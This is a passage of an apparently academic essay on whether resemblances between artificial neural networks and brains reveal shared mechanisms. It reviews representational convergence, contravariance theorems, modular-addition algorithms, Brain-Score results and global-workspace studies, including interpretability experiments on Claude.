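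Their main measure checks whether two networks represent the same pictures as similar. Given a set of 1,000 pictures, it lists each picture's ten nearest neighbours in each network, meaning the ten others that the network represents most similarly. If the two lists for a picture share three entries, that picture scores 0.3. Unrelated lists would score only about 0.01 on average. The networks don't need to have the same number of units or use them in the same way.

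Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by checking whether they represented the same images as close neighbours. The models that could handle more tasks had more similar neighbours, while the weaker models differed both from the strong ones and from each other. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

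Three papers from 2026 question how much of this convergence is real. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. A deeper network, for example, has more layers to compare, so the best-matching pair scores higher by chance. To correct for this, they scrambled the pairing between items and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still shared many of the same close neighbours for each item, even between pictures and text, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

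*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly notes that the trend for better models to be more alike appears only under the nearest-neighbour measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that only small neighbourhoods converge. It argues that earlier comparisons changed both the scale and the property being compared, since the local measures covered only which items were related while the global ones also compared numerical distances. When these are separated, relations converge on a large scale as well, and agreement weakens at every scale as the measure requires more exact distances.

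The networks seem to agree on which things they place close together, but not on the distances between them. Even this much agreement is unlikely to arise by chance. It is better evidence that the networks represent the same relations than that they use the same mechanisms, because many different operations could produce or use the same relations.

### Shared sources behind the agreement

Huh and colleagues compared a varied set of models instead of changing one factor at a time, so their results can't show how much of the agreement comes from shared data or shared designs. However, CLIP models, which are trained on captioned pictures, agreed with language models more closely than other vision models did, and the agreement fell when engineers trained them further to sort pictures into ImageNet's categories. These findings suggest that training on human language makes a vision network more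 like a language model.

The comparison itself also involves human choices, since people selected and described the pictures on Wikipedia. Even a vision model trained without captions learned from photographs that people thought worth taking, much as a language model learned from sentences that people thought worth writing. Two networks that share no training files can therefore still have a common source in people's choices about what to photograph and write.

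In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) say they think networks match brains because both come to favour features that stay useful when conditions change. They also consider a rival explanation, that the match comes from shared image statistics, tasks and architecture. To test the two, they propose keeping the data and architecture fixed while varying the changes that a network experiences in training. If the rival explanation is right, a network's match with the brain should depend mostly on its ordinary accuracy, but if theirs is right, it should also depend on how closely those changes resemble the ones an animal encounters.

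The rival explanation combines two sources of a match, which have different implications for independence. A match that comes from daylight, gravity and the solidity of objects is genuine convergence, because these shape images whether or not a person is holding the camera, but one that comes from what photographers like to photograph depends on human minds.

Shared mistakes can help to detect human influence, just as they can help to show that one pupil copied another. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) reports an earlier study in which language models from three companies estimated the chances of events in 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.77, and the models erred on topics similar to those on which people had erred before ChatGPT existed. The correlation probably overstates human influence,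 because any sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The similarity in topics more strongly suggests that the models picked up human biases from text.

### Engineers who read the same papers

A design may look independent because several teams arrived at it. Spiro catalogued 14 features of AI architectures that were each invented three to five times by different research groups working on different applications. Attention, by this count, was invented five times. Four inventions remain if we count only those with different applications and no authors in common. They were in language, images, video and systems that combine several kinds of data. Spiro compares this with the repeated evolution of camera eyes.

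Spiro concedes that research groups, unlike biological lineages, can learn about each other's designs. Shared conferences and preprints may have spread ideas between the groups, so Spiro says the counts of independent inventions are upper limits. The attention mechanism in vision transformers, for example, came from language models. A rule based only on the application and the list of authors could count this transfer as a second invention.

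If five inventions were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of some common demand, the combined ratio would be 3.2 million. If one team had the idea and four others adopted it, the ratio would be little more than 20. Adoption shows that the idea was useful in several fields, but not that each field would have led engineers to it.

Spiro also calculates, from some 20 major research groups, that convergence per lineage is about 50,000 times as intense in AI as in biology, and attributes this to directed search. Copying would produce the same figure. Distinguishing the two would require the equivalent of a family tree, showing which papers each team had read, when it began work, and whether its design shares arbitrary details with an earlier one. Another weakness is that the comparison with eyes describes both attention and eyes as "selective information gathering", which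 would also describe a search engine.

### Four kinds of system in order of independence

The following table orders systems from least to most independent of humans. The last column gives a resemblance that would still be informative despite what the system received from people.

| System | What it received from people | A more informative resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Text, and often ratings of its answers | The order or method of processing a sentence |
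| Image network with human labels | Photographs and the categories to sort them into | Features that the categories don't specify, such as edge filters |
| Network trained without labels | Photographs or videos | Separation of objects into kinds, such as animals and tools |
| Agent trained only in simulation | The simulated world, the body and the goal | A solution that nobody built into the world or the goal |

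Labels matter most when the resemblance is in how systems group objects. A network given the names of animals and tools may separate the two because of those labels, but labels can't explain the same separation in a network trained without them. Huh and colleagues cite work by Yamini Bansal and colleagues in which networks trained without labels aligned closely with networks trained with them, so labels can't account for most of what these networks have in common. The V-JEPA models that ranked highest in the comparison by Höfling and colleagues were also trained without labels.

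CLIP falls between language models and networks trained on simple labels. A caption mentions relations, actions and settings as well as objects, so it conveys much more of a person's view of the picture than a single category does. Calling such a network a "vision model" obscures how much language was used to train it.

Agents in a simulation need no human data, but their designers can still influence the result. The disputed grid-cell networks are highly independent in the source of their data, but not in their training targets, which their designers chose. A simulated animal that began to protect an injured leg would be a better case, if it had never been rewarded for doing so or given data from a real animal. The same behaviour in the robotic patient would be no evidence of a shared function, because its designers would have programmed it.

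The strength of the evidence depends on how specific the resemblance is, as well as on how independent the system is of humans. A language model that matches a brain in a precise detail that no text mentions would provide better evidence than a simulated agent that matches a brain only in some loose way that many mechanisms would produce.

### What a cleaner experiment would withhold

For vision, researchers could remove nearly everything that people contributed. They would train a network without labels or captions, using video from a robot that moves around on its own, so that no photographer chooses the subject or centers it. The network would have as little of the convolutional layout as possible. The researchers would choose the network and its settings without consulting brain recordings, and would write down which layer should match which brain area before comparing them.

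Researchers could then restore the human contributions one at a time, starting with ordinary photographs, then adding category labels, and then captions. The increase in the match at each step would show how much that contribution mattered, provided they also tried other orders. They could also test an untrained copy of the network and a simple map of brightness and contrast to see how much of the original match required learning.

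Independence is harder to test in language models, because a model that wasn't trained on human text can't process the sentences researchers use to compare it with a brain. Researchers could remove one subject from the training text, such as descriptions of fear, and see whether the model still developed something that did the same job as fear. But training a capable model takes more text than anyone could check, and people mention their feelings when writing about almost everything.

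Another possibility, suggested by Andrews and Birch, is to compare vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods to find the features sentience requires, and then look for those features in AI. This would work best if sentience evolved separately in the three groups. If their common ancestor, a worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago, was sentient, they provide only one case of sentience evolving, and they might share a feature only because they all inherited it.

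Researchers could also put agents in a simulated world where they can succeed only by inventing signals for each other. These agents would learn nothing from human writing, but they also couldn't understand English sentences, so researchers would have to compare how the agents' networks and human brains are organised. For example, they could test whether one part of a network handles the meaning of a signal and another the order of signals, and whether disabling each part causes the same kind of failure as damage to the corresponding part of a human brain.

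## Whether the same task forces the same mechanism

A network trained without human data could still perform the same task as a brain through a different mechanism. An unplanned match between the two is good evidence of a shared function only if few mechanisms can perform the task. According to Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, and those solutions are more alike.

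### How difficulty limits the solutions

Cao and Yamins compare telling apart two geometric shapes on a plain grey background with sorting photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories. A huge variety of networks could do the first, but most would fail at the second. Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. The solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B, so A can't have more solutions than B.

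Cao and Yamins accept that this makes the principle a tautology, but they draw practical advice from it. They recommend starting with a demanding, natural task instead of simplifying the task to understand it, as neuroscientists usually do, because a simplified task has many solutions that the brain doesn't use.

The tautology covers only the number of solutions, and concluding that the remaining solutions resemble each other requires a further premise. If ten designs solve the easy task and two of them also solve the hard one, those two could be the least alike of the ten. The definition also leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. A network that recognises objects may be unable to add, and one that adds may be unable to recognise objects, so neither task is harder in this sense.

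Cao and Yamins distinguish four ways in which a task and evolutionary history could combine.

| Scenario | Possible solutions | Solutions that evolved | Should a network that does the task resemble the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One, which only one evolutionary path could reach | That one | Yes |
| Convergent | Several, all similar | Similar ones in distant lineages | Yes |
| Contingent | Several, quite different | Only one, by historical accident | Not necessarily |
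| Multiple | Several, quite different | More than one of them | Not necessarily |

Swimming fins, which evolved separately in several lineages, are an example of the convergent scenario. A biologist who finds only one solution in nature can't tell whether it is the only one possible or one of several that could have evolved. Training artificial networks on the same task can help. If they keep finding other solutions, the task alone did not force the brain's solution. For example, most networks trained to track position learned to do so without grid cells.

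Cao and Yamins give two reasons for thinking that object recognition is hard enough to force similar solutions. The first is that engineers tried many methods that failed, and the second is that evolution and computer vision arrived at similar solutions. The failures show that good solutions are hard to find, but there could still be many kinds of them. The second reason depends on networks and brains resembling each other, so it can't also be used to show that the resemblance is deep.

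### From similar layers to similar units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems about two networks, A and B. Two layers are weakly aligned if weighted sums of the values in one, plus constants, reproduce the values in the other. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one has its own counterpart in the other, with the same values up to a change of scale. Both definitions use a unit's value before it applies its activation function, which in the simplest case is a ReLU that replaces negative values with zero.

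Suppose two units in network A have the values p and q, while two units in network B have the values p + q and p − q. The layers are weakly aligned, because adding and subtracting converts either pair of values into the other, but not strongly aligned, because no unit in A matches a unit in B. The table shows what happens when both networks replace negative values with zero.

| p | q | Outputs of A | Outputs of B |
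|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

After the ReLU, no weighted sum of A's outputs plus a constant can reproduce B's first output. Matching the last three rows requires the constant and both weights to be zero, but then the first row would give 0 instead of 2. The ReLU removed the weak alignment because the units did not match one to one.

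The first theorem follows from this effect. If two successive layers are both weakly aligned, every unit that the network uses in the earlier layer must have a counterpart. A unit counts as used if the inputs push its value both above and below zero and the next layer gives its output some weight. Yamins and Nayebi prove that

share of matched units ≥ m ÷ d

where d is the number of units in A's layer. The number m is the fewest used units with which a network of the same general layout could do the task to the required accuracy. If the task requires 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80% of them match. If the layer has 1,000, the theorem guarantees only 8%.

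The measure accounts for difficulty through m, because a hard task forces the layer to use more units. Unlike the earlier definition, it can rank any two tasks for a given layout.

### How alignment spreads backwards

A second theorem explains why successive layers might be aligned. It assumes only that the final layers of A and B are weakly aligned. Each value in a final layer is a weighted sum of outputs from the layer before. If that earlier layer has no redundant units, only one set of units could have produced those sums, apart from rare exceptions, so the two earlier layers must contain the same units. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier layer in turn, back towards the input.

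Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, after a pattern that Imran Thobani and colleagues found in AlexNet-like networks trained from different random weights. The networks were close to weak alignment before each ReLU, less aligned after it, and more closely aligned again at the next weighted sum.

Real networks never match exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that allows for error. The share of units that match to an accuracy of θ, where 1 is perfect, is at least

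1 − (e × L)² ÷ ((1 − θ)² × d)

where e is the mismatch in the final layers and L is the most that this mismatch can grow on the way back. Take a layer of 100 units, a required accuracy of 0.9, and a mismatch that can double at each of five steps, so that L is 32. If e is 0.01, at least 90% of the units match. If e is 0.05, the result is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. In a deep network, the final layers may have to agree very closely before the theorem has any force. Nobody has yet calculated these growth factors for standard architectures.

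### Whether brains and large networks meet the conditions

The backward argument depends on several conditions:

- Neither network has redundant units.
- The final layers are weakly aligned, or very nearly so.
- Training does not steer the weights towards the rare exceptions, such as a block of layers that together change nothing.
- Small mismatches do not grow too much from layer to layer.
- Both networks use ReLUs or a smooth version of them, in layers that researchers can pair up.

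Yamins and Nayebi argue indirectly that large networks use most of their units. Larger models trained on more data keep improving, so the extra capacity is probably useful. They suggest testing this by removing units, or by narrowing a layer and retraining the network. There are also reasons to expect redundancy, such as dropout, which encourages a network to spread information across spare units because any unit may be missing during training.

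Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution removes redundancy from brains because redundancy wastes energy. But neurons are noisy and sometimes die, so evolution could also favor keeping duplicates.

If training picked weights evenly from all the possibilities, the exceptions would have a probability of zero, but training doesn't work that way. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

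The condition on the final layers is the most doubtful, because a task determines the right answers but not every value in the final layer. Two networks can label every photograph correctly and still give quite different scores to the wrong labels. The theorem shows that if two networks without redundancy compute nearly the same final values, they must compute them in nearly the same way, but it doesn't show that doing the same task leads to the same final values.

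For a brain, it isn't clear which neurons would count as the final layer. IT is one candidate, but even the best networks leave much of its activity unexplained. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) breaks human brain responses down into separate patterns that recur reliably, and measures how well a model recovers each one. In some cases, a trained network and a random one had similar overall accuracy but recovered different patterns.

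The principle has some direct support. Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment on recurrent networks by Ann Huang and colleagues, in which harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike across different random starts, although their weights became less alike. A demanding task may therefore constrain what a network computes but not its wiring.

### Better recognition without a better match to IT

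If harder tasks leave fewer solutions, networks that recognise objects better should resemble the brain more closely. They did for some years after the 2014 comparisons with IT. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that the trend had reversed. They first examined 104 networks on Brain-Score, a public site that scores how well models predict neural recordings. In all three sets of IT recordings, predictions got worse as accuracy on ImageNet improved.

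They then tested 135 networks on recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 images, but in many positions, so the researchers could map which parts of an image excited each neuron. A small network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as another network with 84.9% accuracy. The neurons responded to faces, to other objects and to things that usually accompany faces, but the best-fitting units in the most accurate networks often responded strongly to the background. The neurons came from parts of IT chosen for their response to faces, so they may not be typical of IT as a whole.

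Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that the best Brain-Score predictions of IT improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. At the peak, the networks explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. The researchers also tested hundreds of networks from a public library, of which 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. One of the four, released in 2023, matched IT no better than a network from 2019.

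Their explanation is that accurate networks rely on cues that primates don't use, such as background textures and watermarks. To test this, they asked people to highlight the parts of photographs that help identify an object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. Agreement rose with accuracy at first, then fell sharply among the most accurate networks.

In the 2023 experiments, Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks to classify photographs while relying on the parts that people had highlighted. These networks predicted the responses of the IT neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network did. Networks with familiar architectures can therefore do the task with features closer to the brain's, but ordinary training doesn't force them to. The improved match is also weaker evidence of independent convergence, because the training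 used human judgments.

These results don't refute the tautology, since fewer networks reach 85% accuracy than 70%. The principle also gives no reason to expect a brain-like solution above human accuracy, where the human brain is no longer one of the solutions. But the decline began before networks reached human accuracy, so this can't fully explain it. Cao and Yamins could reply that sorting internet photographs is not the task that shaped a monkey's vision. This is plausible, but the principle is hard to test if any mismatch can be attributed to the choice of task.

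Larger comparisons have found a plateau instead of a decline. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) covers over 600 networks trained under controlled conditions. As the networks grew, their match with neurons levelled off, while their match with behaviour kept improving. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) reports the same plateau in eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. A recurrent network modelled on the visual cortex did better than vision transformers after little training, but the gap narrowed with much more training, and some transformers overtook the recurrent network.

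The architectures thus converged on similar scores, but training on visual tasks alone did not bring them to the highest scores they could reach. When Gokce and colleagues also trained networks directly on brain recordings, the networks' match to the brain usually improved moderately, and the gains carried over to other recordings. The shared plateau is evidence that training on these tasks and images produces some of the same responses as the visual cortex, but something that ordinary training leaves out must also have shaped the visual cortex.

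### Two ways to add on a clock

Object recognition is so complicated that researchers can rarely work out the whole procedure from a network's weights. Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, is much easier to study. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle, and Zhong and colleagues found two ways they then reached the answer. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. The "pizza" algorithm finds the point inside the circle halfway between them. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The table uses a 12-hour clock with a radius of 1, and measures angles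 from 12.

| Sum | Answer | Clock: total angle | Pizza: angle of the line | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 300° | None | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of the pizza algorithm. The midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network scored 91.4% and a clock network scored 100%.

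The algorithms also use different operations. The clock multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention makes possible, while the pizza uses only absolute values, which ReLUs can easily produce. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found that networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as it increased. Wider networks switched only at stronger attention. Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms, and only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles.

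The two algorithms also illustrate the gap in the zippering argument, which is that perfect performance on the same task doesn't guarantee weakly aligned final layers. Both get every answer right, but a pizza network gives the correct answer a higher score when the midpoint is further from the centre. A pure clock network would give identical scores for 12 + 1 and 10 + 3, so no weighted sum of its scores could reproduce a pizza network's different scores for the two.

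McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. In the networks, each circle similarly raises the scores of a set of candidate answers, and the right answer is the one whose score every circle raises. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. The number of circles grew only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, as their theory predicted.

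Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025) go further and conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise in practice. They examined hundreds of trained networks, plus one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published. In both published networks, the first layer arranged the inputs as a disc of midpoints. Networks that received the two numbers separately formed a torus instead, but a weighted sum can flatten that torus into the disc.

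Whether these networks share a mechanism therefore depends on how much detail researchers include when they describe it. All of the networks narrow down a list of candidates, but a part that averages two numbers has a different causal role from one that keeps them separate. The convergence is better evidence of a shared general strategy than of shared operations. Cao and Yamins would probably expect this variety, because they think simple tasks have many solutions and modular addition is a simple task.

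### Limits that choose between solutions

In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) doubt that a task alone can ever determine an algorithm, since many kinds of network can do any task in many ways. They think the choice is narrowed by a network's architecture and a few biological limits, especially the need to save energy and the fact that neurons can't fire at negative rates.

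Whittington and Dorrell illustrate this with an experiment by Devon Jarvis and colleagues. A network has to sort four points at the corners of a square into two classes, with diagonally opposite corners in the same class. A third coordinate also separates the classes, by a small or large gap. If the gap is large, the network uses two units to get the answer from the third coordinate. If it is small, the network uses four units, one for each corner. Both solutions are available in either case, but Whittington and Dorrell show that the gap determines which one uses less energy. When the gap is small, using the third coordinate takes a lot of energy because the network needs large weights to amplify it.

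Architecture can have as large an effect. Whittington and Dorrell describe networks that were all trained to remember arbitrary sequences but came to resemble different parts of the brain. Ordinary recurrent networks stored the items in separate slots, much as the prefrontal cortex seems to. Networks with an additional memory store learned to track their position in the sequence, more like the hippocampus and the regions around it.

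If Whittington and Dorrell are right, a match between a network and the brain is evidence that they share a combination of task, architecture and limits. The task may be the only one of these that researchers deliberately matched, which makes it easy to overestimate how much of the similarity the task explains.

### Edge detectors without object recognition

Different tasks can also produce the same feature. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a single-layer network to transmit images accurately while keeping its total activity low, a method called sparse coding. The network wasn't trained to recognise anything, but it developed filters much like the edge detectors in V1 and AlexNet.

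This is probably because natural images are full of edges. An edge affects many neighbouring pixels, so a single unit that detects it can summarise them all. That is useful both for compressing an image and for recognising what is in it.

Suppose edge filters have a 90% chance of forming in a network trained to recognise objects, the same chance in one trained to compress natural images, and a 2% chance in one trained on random dots. Finding edge filters then gives a likelihood ratio of 45 for natural images over random dots, but only 1 for recognition over compression. The filters are good evidence that V1 and AlexNet are both adapted to natural images, but no evidence that either serves to recognise objects rather than compress images.

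Yamins and Nayebi present AlexNet's filters as an example of detailed structure that emerges because a network has to perform a hard task. Their theorems could explain why two networks trained on the same hard task would share such filters. But the theorems don't show that only a hard task would produce these filters, and sparse coding produces them without one.

V1 neurons are not exactly edge filters, and an early layer of a deep network trained to recognise objects predicts their responses considerably better than sparse coding does. Cao and Yamins conclude that V1 is better understood as the front end of a system that must eventually recognise objects. They are right to compare the two tasks where their predictions differ, but the deep network also has a more elaborate architecture, which could explain its advantage. A fairer test would train two copies of the same deep network, one to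 compress images and the other to recognise objects.

Even identical edge detectors can have different causal roles. An edge signal helps reconstruct the image in the sparse-coding network, whereas in AlexNet it helps later layers choose a label.

### Varying the task and the images separately

*When neural network representations converge* (van Bree, 2024) considers two explanations for why networks develop similar features. The features may reflect the statistics of the training images, or they may reflect limits that any efficient solution to the task must respect. The post discusses Chen and Bonner's finding that features shared by many networks also tend to match human brain activity. Van Bree points out that brains don't learn from ImageNet, which suggests that the shared features don't just reflect that dataset's statistics. However, ImageNet and everyday scenes share many statistics,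 such as an abundance of edges, so the features could still reflect the statistics of natural images in general.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing the task and the images independently.

| Does the feature survive a new task? | Does it survive new images? | Most likely source of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Statistics of the images |
| No | Yes | Demands of the task |
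| Yes | Yes | Architecture or method of learning |
| No | No | A particular combination of task and images |

*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* covers part of this design by training networks on the same task with three kinds of image. Networks trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain more closely than those trained on satellite images or pictures of cells. The choice of images therefore affects the match even when the task stays the same, so the task may explain less of the match than the contravariance principle implies.

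## Whether origin matters once the mechanism has been inspected

One could object that attention to origins is a mistake, because functional similarity depends on what two components do, not on how they came to do it. On this view, discounting a similarity because an engineer copied the design commits the genetic fallacy, judging something by its source instead of its merits.

The objection is right about what functional similarity is, but origin can still be evidence of it. A doctor who suspects malaria asks where the patient has travelled because travel changes the probability of infection, even though it isn't part of the disease. The patient's travel history matters much less once the doctor has seen the parasite in a blood sample.

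### How inspection replaces history

If researchers knew the causal roles of both components completely, the origin of the resemblance would add nothing:

P(shared function | both causal roles, origin) = P(shared function | both causal roles)

Statisticians say the causal roles "screen off" the origin. Real tests are less decisive. The table takes two results from the earlier worked example, 23% for a copied structure and 83% for an unplanned match, and adds either a weak or a strong test of what the components do. The numbers are again invented. Components that share a function are three times as likely to pass the weak test as components that don't, and 95 times as likely to pass the strong one.

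| Evidence about what the components do | Copied structure | Unplanned match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 83% |
| They pass a weak test | 47% | 94% |
| They pass a strong test | 97% | 99.8% |
| Researchers know that the causal roles are the same | 100% | 100% |

Origin makes a difference of 60 percentage points before any test and only about 3 after the strong one.

The calculation assumes that origin affects a system's chance of passing the test only by affecting whether the system has the function. That assumption fails if the process that produced the resemblance also trained the system to pass the test, as in the gaming problem. Origin therefore also helps researchers decide which tests to trust.

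Inspecting a mechanism can't show whether a task tends to produce it. A working copy of a brain mechanism shares the original's function, but it isn't evidence that training would have produced the mechanism without copying. Origin still matters to that question, even when we know what the mechanism does in both systems.

### Two workspaces that engineers designed

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, holds that many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and compete for access to a workspace with limited capacity. The workspace broadcasts its contents to all of them, and according to the theory this broadcast makes the contents conscious.

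Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built networks to this design in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. In an ordinary transformer, each position in the input exchanges information directly with the others. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) calls this kind of arrangement a pairwise architecture and contrasts it with a workspace, where modules pool their information. Goyal and colleagues replaced the direct exchanges with a small shared memory. At each stage the modules compete to write to it through attention weights, and in one version only a fixed number of the highest-scoring modules may write. Every module then reads the memory. With 100 modules, pairwise exchange takes 10,000 comparisons, while writing to and reading from eight memory slots takes 1,600.

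Goyal and colleagues tested the design on several tasks against a network that applied pairwise attention twice and a version whose memory did not persist. They report that the shared channel and the persistent memory both mattered. Such comparisons show that a workspace is useful to a network, but not that the modules use the workspace's contents as the theory describes.

Engineers developed the Perceiver, a neural network, for purposes unrelated to global workspace theory. One attention step reads its inputs into a store of limited size, a second processes the contents, and a third sends out the result. Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022), in *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, argue that it meets four requirements of the theory: it can handle a changing set of modules, select among them, hold information over time and manipulate what it holds.

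They trained the Perceiver and three altered versions on seven tasks in which digits appeared in the quadrants of an image. The table gives accuracy on three of these tasks. In the first, the digit moved to a new quadrant after training. In the second, the network had to recall the digit from two steps earlier while ignoring a distractor. In the third, it had to add or compare the digits in cued positions.

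| Version | Moved digit | Recall with distractor | Cued digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Perceiver | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| No attention inside the store | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| No attention for reading and writing | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Juliani and colleagues conclude that both kinds of attention are necessary, because only the full Perceiver did better than chance with the cued digits. But by their own figures, the version without attention inside the store did too, also scoring 0.56. The evidence that reading and writing require attention is strong, while the evidence for attention inside the store comes mainly from the distractor task, where the full Perceiver significantly outperformed both versions that lacked it.

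The Perceiver's store is more independent of the theory than the workspace that Goyal and colleagues built, but engineers chose its layout, so it is not a case of discovered convergence. Juliani and colleagues also describe the theory loosely. They treat selective attention as equivalent to ignition, the sudden and self-amplifying entry of information into the workspace, but none of their tasks tests whether entry is sudden.

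### A workspace that a network barely used

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, show how little the design of a workspace can reveal about its function. They consider a network with two modules, one that stores who holds each object and one that stores where each person is. The network could find the football by having the first module send the name of the person holding it and the second look up that person's location. He and Wu call this recombination, and the theory requires it. But the message could instead contain the finished answer, which the second module would only pass on. Cutting the channel would ruin the network's performance in either case.

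Their test distinguishes the two by replacing the message. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers replace the first module's message from the original input with its message from the second.

| What the second module does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
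| Passes on the finished answer | Kitchen |
| Combines it with its own knowledge | Hospital |

The test was right in all 4,096 cases on small networks that He and Wu had built to work one way or the other. They then applied it to networks that had learned to use a workspace through training. One barely used its broadcast. Two others differed only in their training data, yet one passed on finished answers and the other recombined. Neither accuracy nor cutting the channel distinguished these two. Broadcasting was still the intended function of the barely used workspace, because its designers built it for that, but the workspace played hardly any of the causal role.

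He and Wu also built a small language model, with 6.9 million weights, whose modules can communicate only through a workspace. When they replaced a message in the workspace, the model gave the recombined answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% when they left the message alone. They then kept the new message but restored the original request that the second module sends to its own memory. This brought back the original answer in all but one case, so the message works by changing what the module looks up. These results are much better evidence of a workspace than the model's design is.

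### An undesigned workspace in Claude

Some researchers have reported a workspace that formed without anyone designing it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They began by looking for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer they calculated

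J = average of ∂(final activity) ÷ ∂(activity in this layer)

over a thousand prompts. The derivative measures how a small change in the layer affects the final activity, from which the model chooses its present and later words. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt. From J they obtained a direction of activity for each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. Pushing a layer in the "spider" direction makes the model more disposed to say "spider", now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity.

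When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" there, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer, and that the swap did not work merely because the "spider" direction contained some trace of "8".

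To test for broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in questions that used a concept in different ways. Swapping France for China, for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked well for countries but badly for numbers. This is good evidence that many parts of the model can read the same representation, but the failures mean that a good deal of processing may bypass it.

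The theory also predicts that routine processing should not need the workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions across a wide band of layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero, while the model could still judge the sentiment of a text about as well as before. These contrasts are better evidence for the theory than a drop in overall performance would be, since almost any damage could cause such a drop.

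The evidence of self-monitoring is weaker. When the model was told to suppress a thought and failed, "damn" appeared in its J-space. People often write such words after a failure, so a model could learn the association from text without checking its own performance. The J-space existed before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant, but the assistant's point of view appeared in it only after that training.

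Other researchers have confirmed parts of the result. According to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weights model. Gurnee and colleagues also cite work by Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues, who used a different method and found that the middle layers contain a core that combines information, while the layers on either side are more redundant.

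### Objections to calling it a workspace

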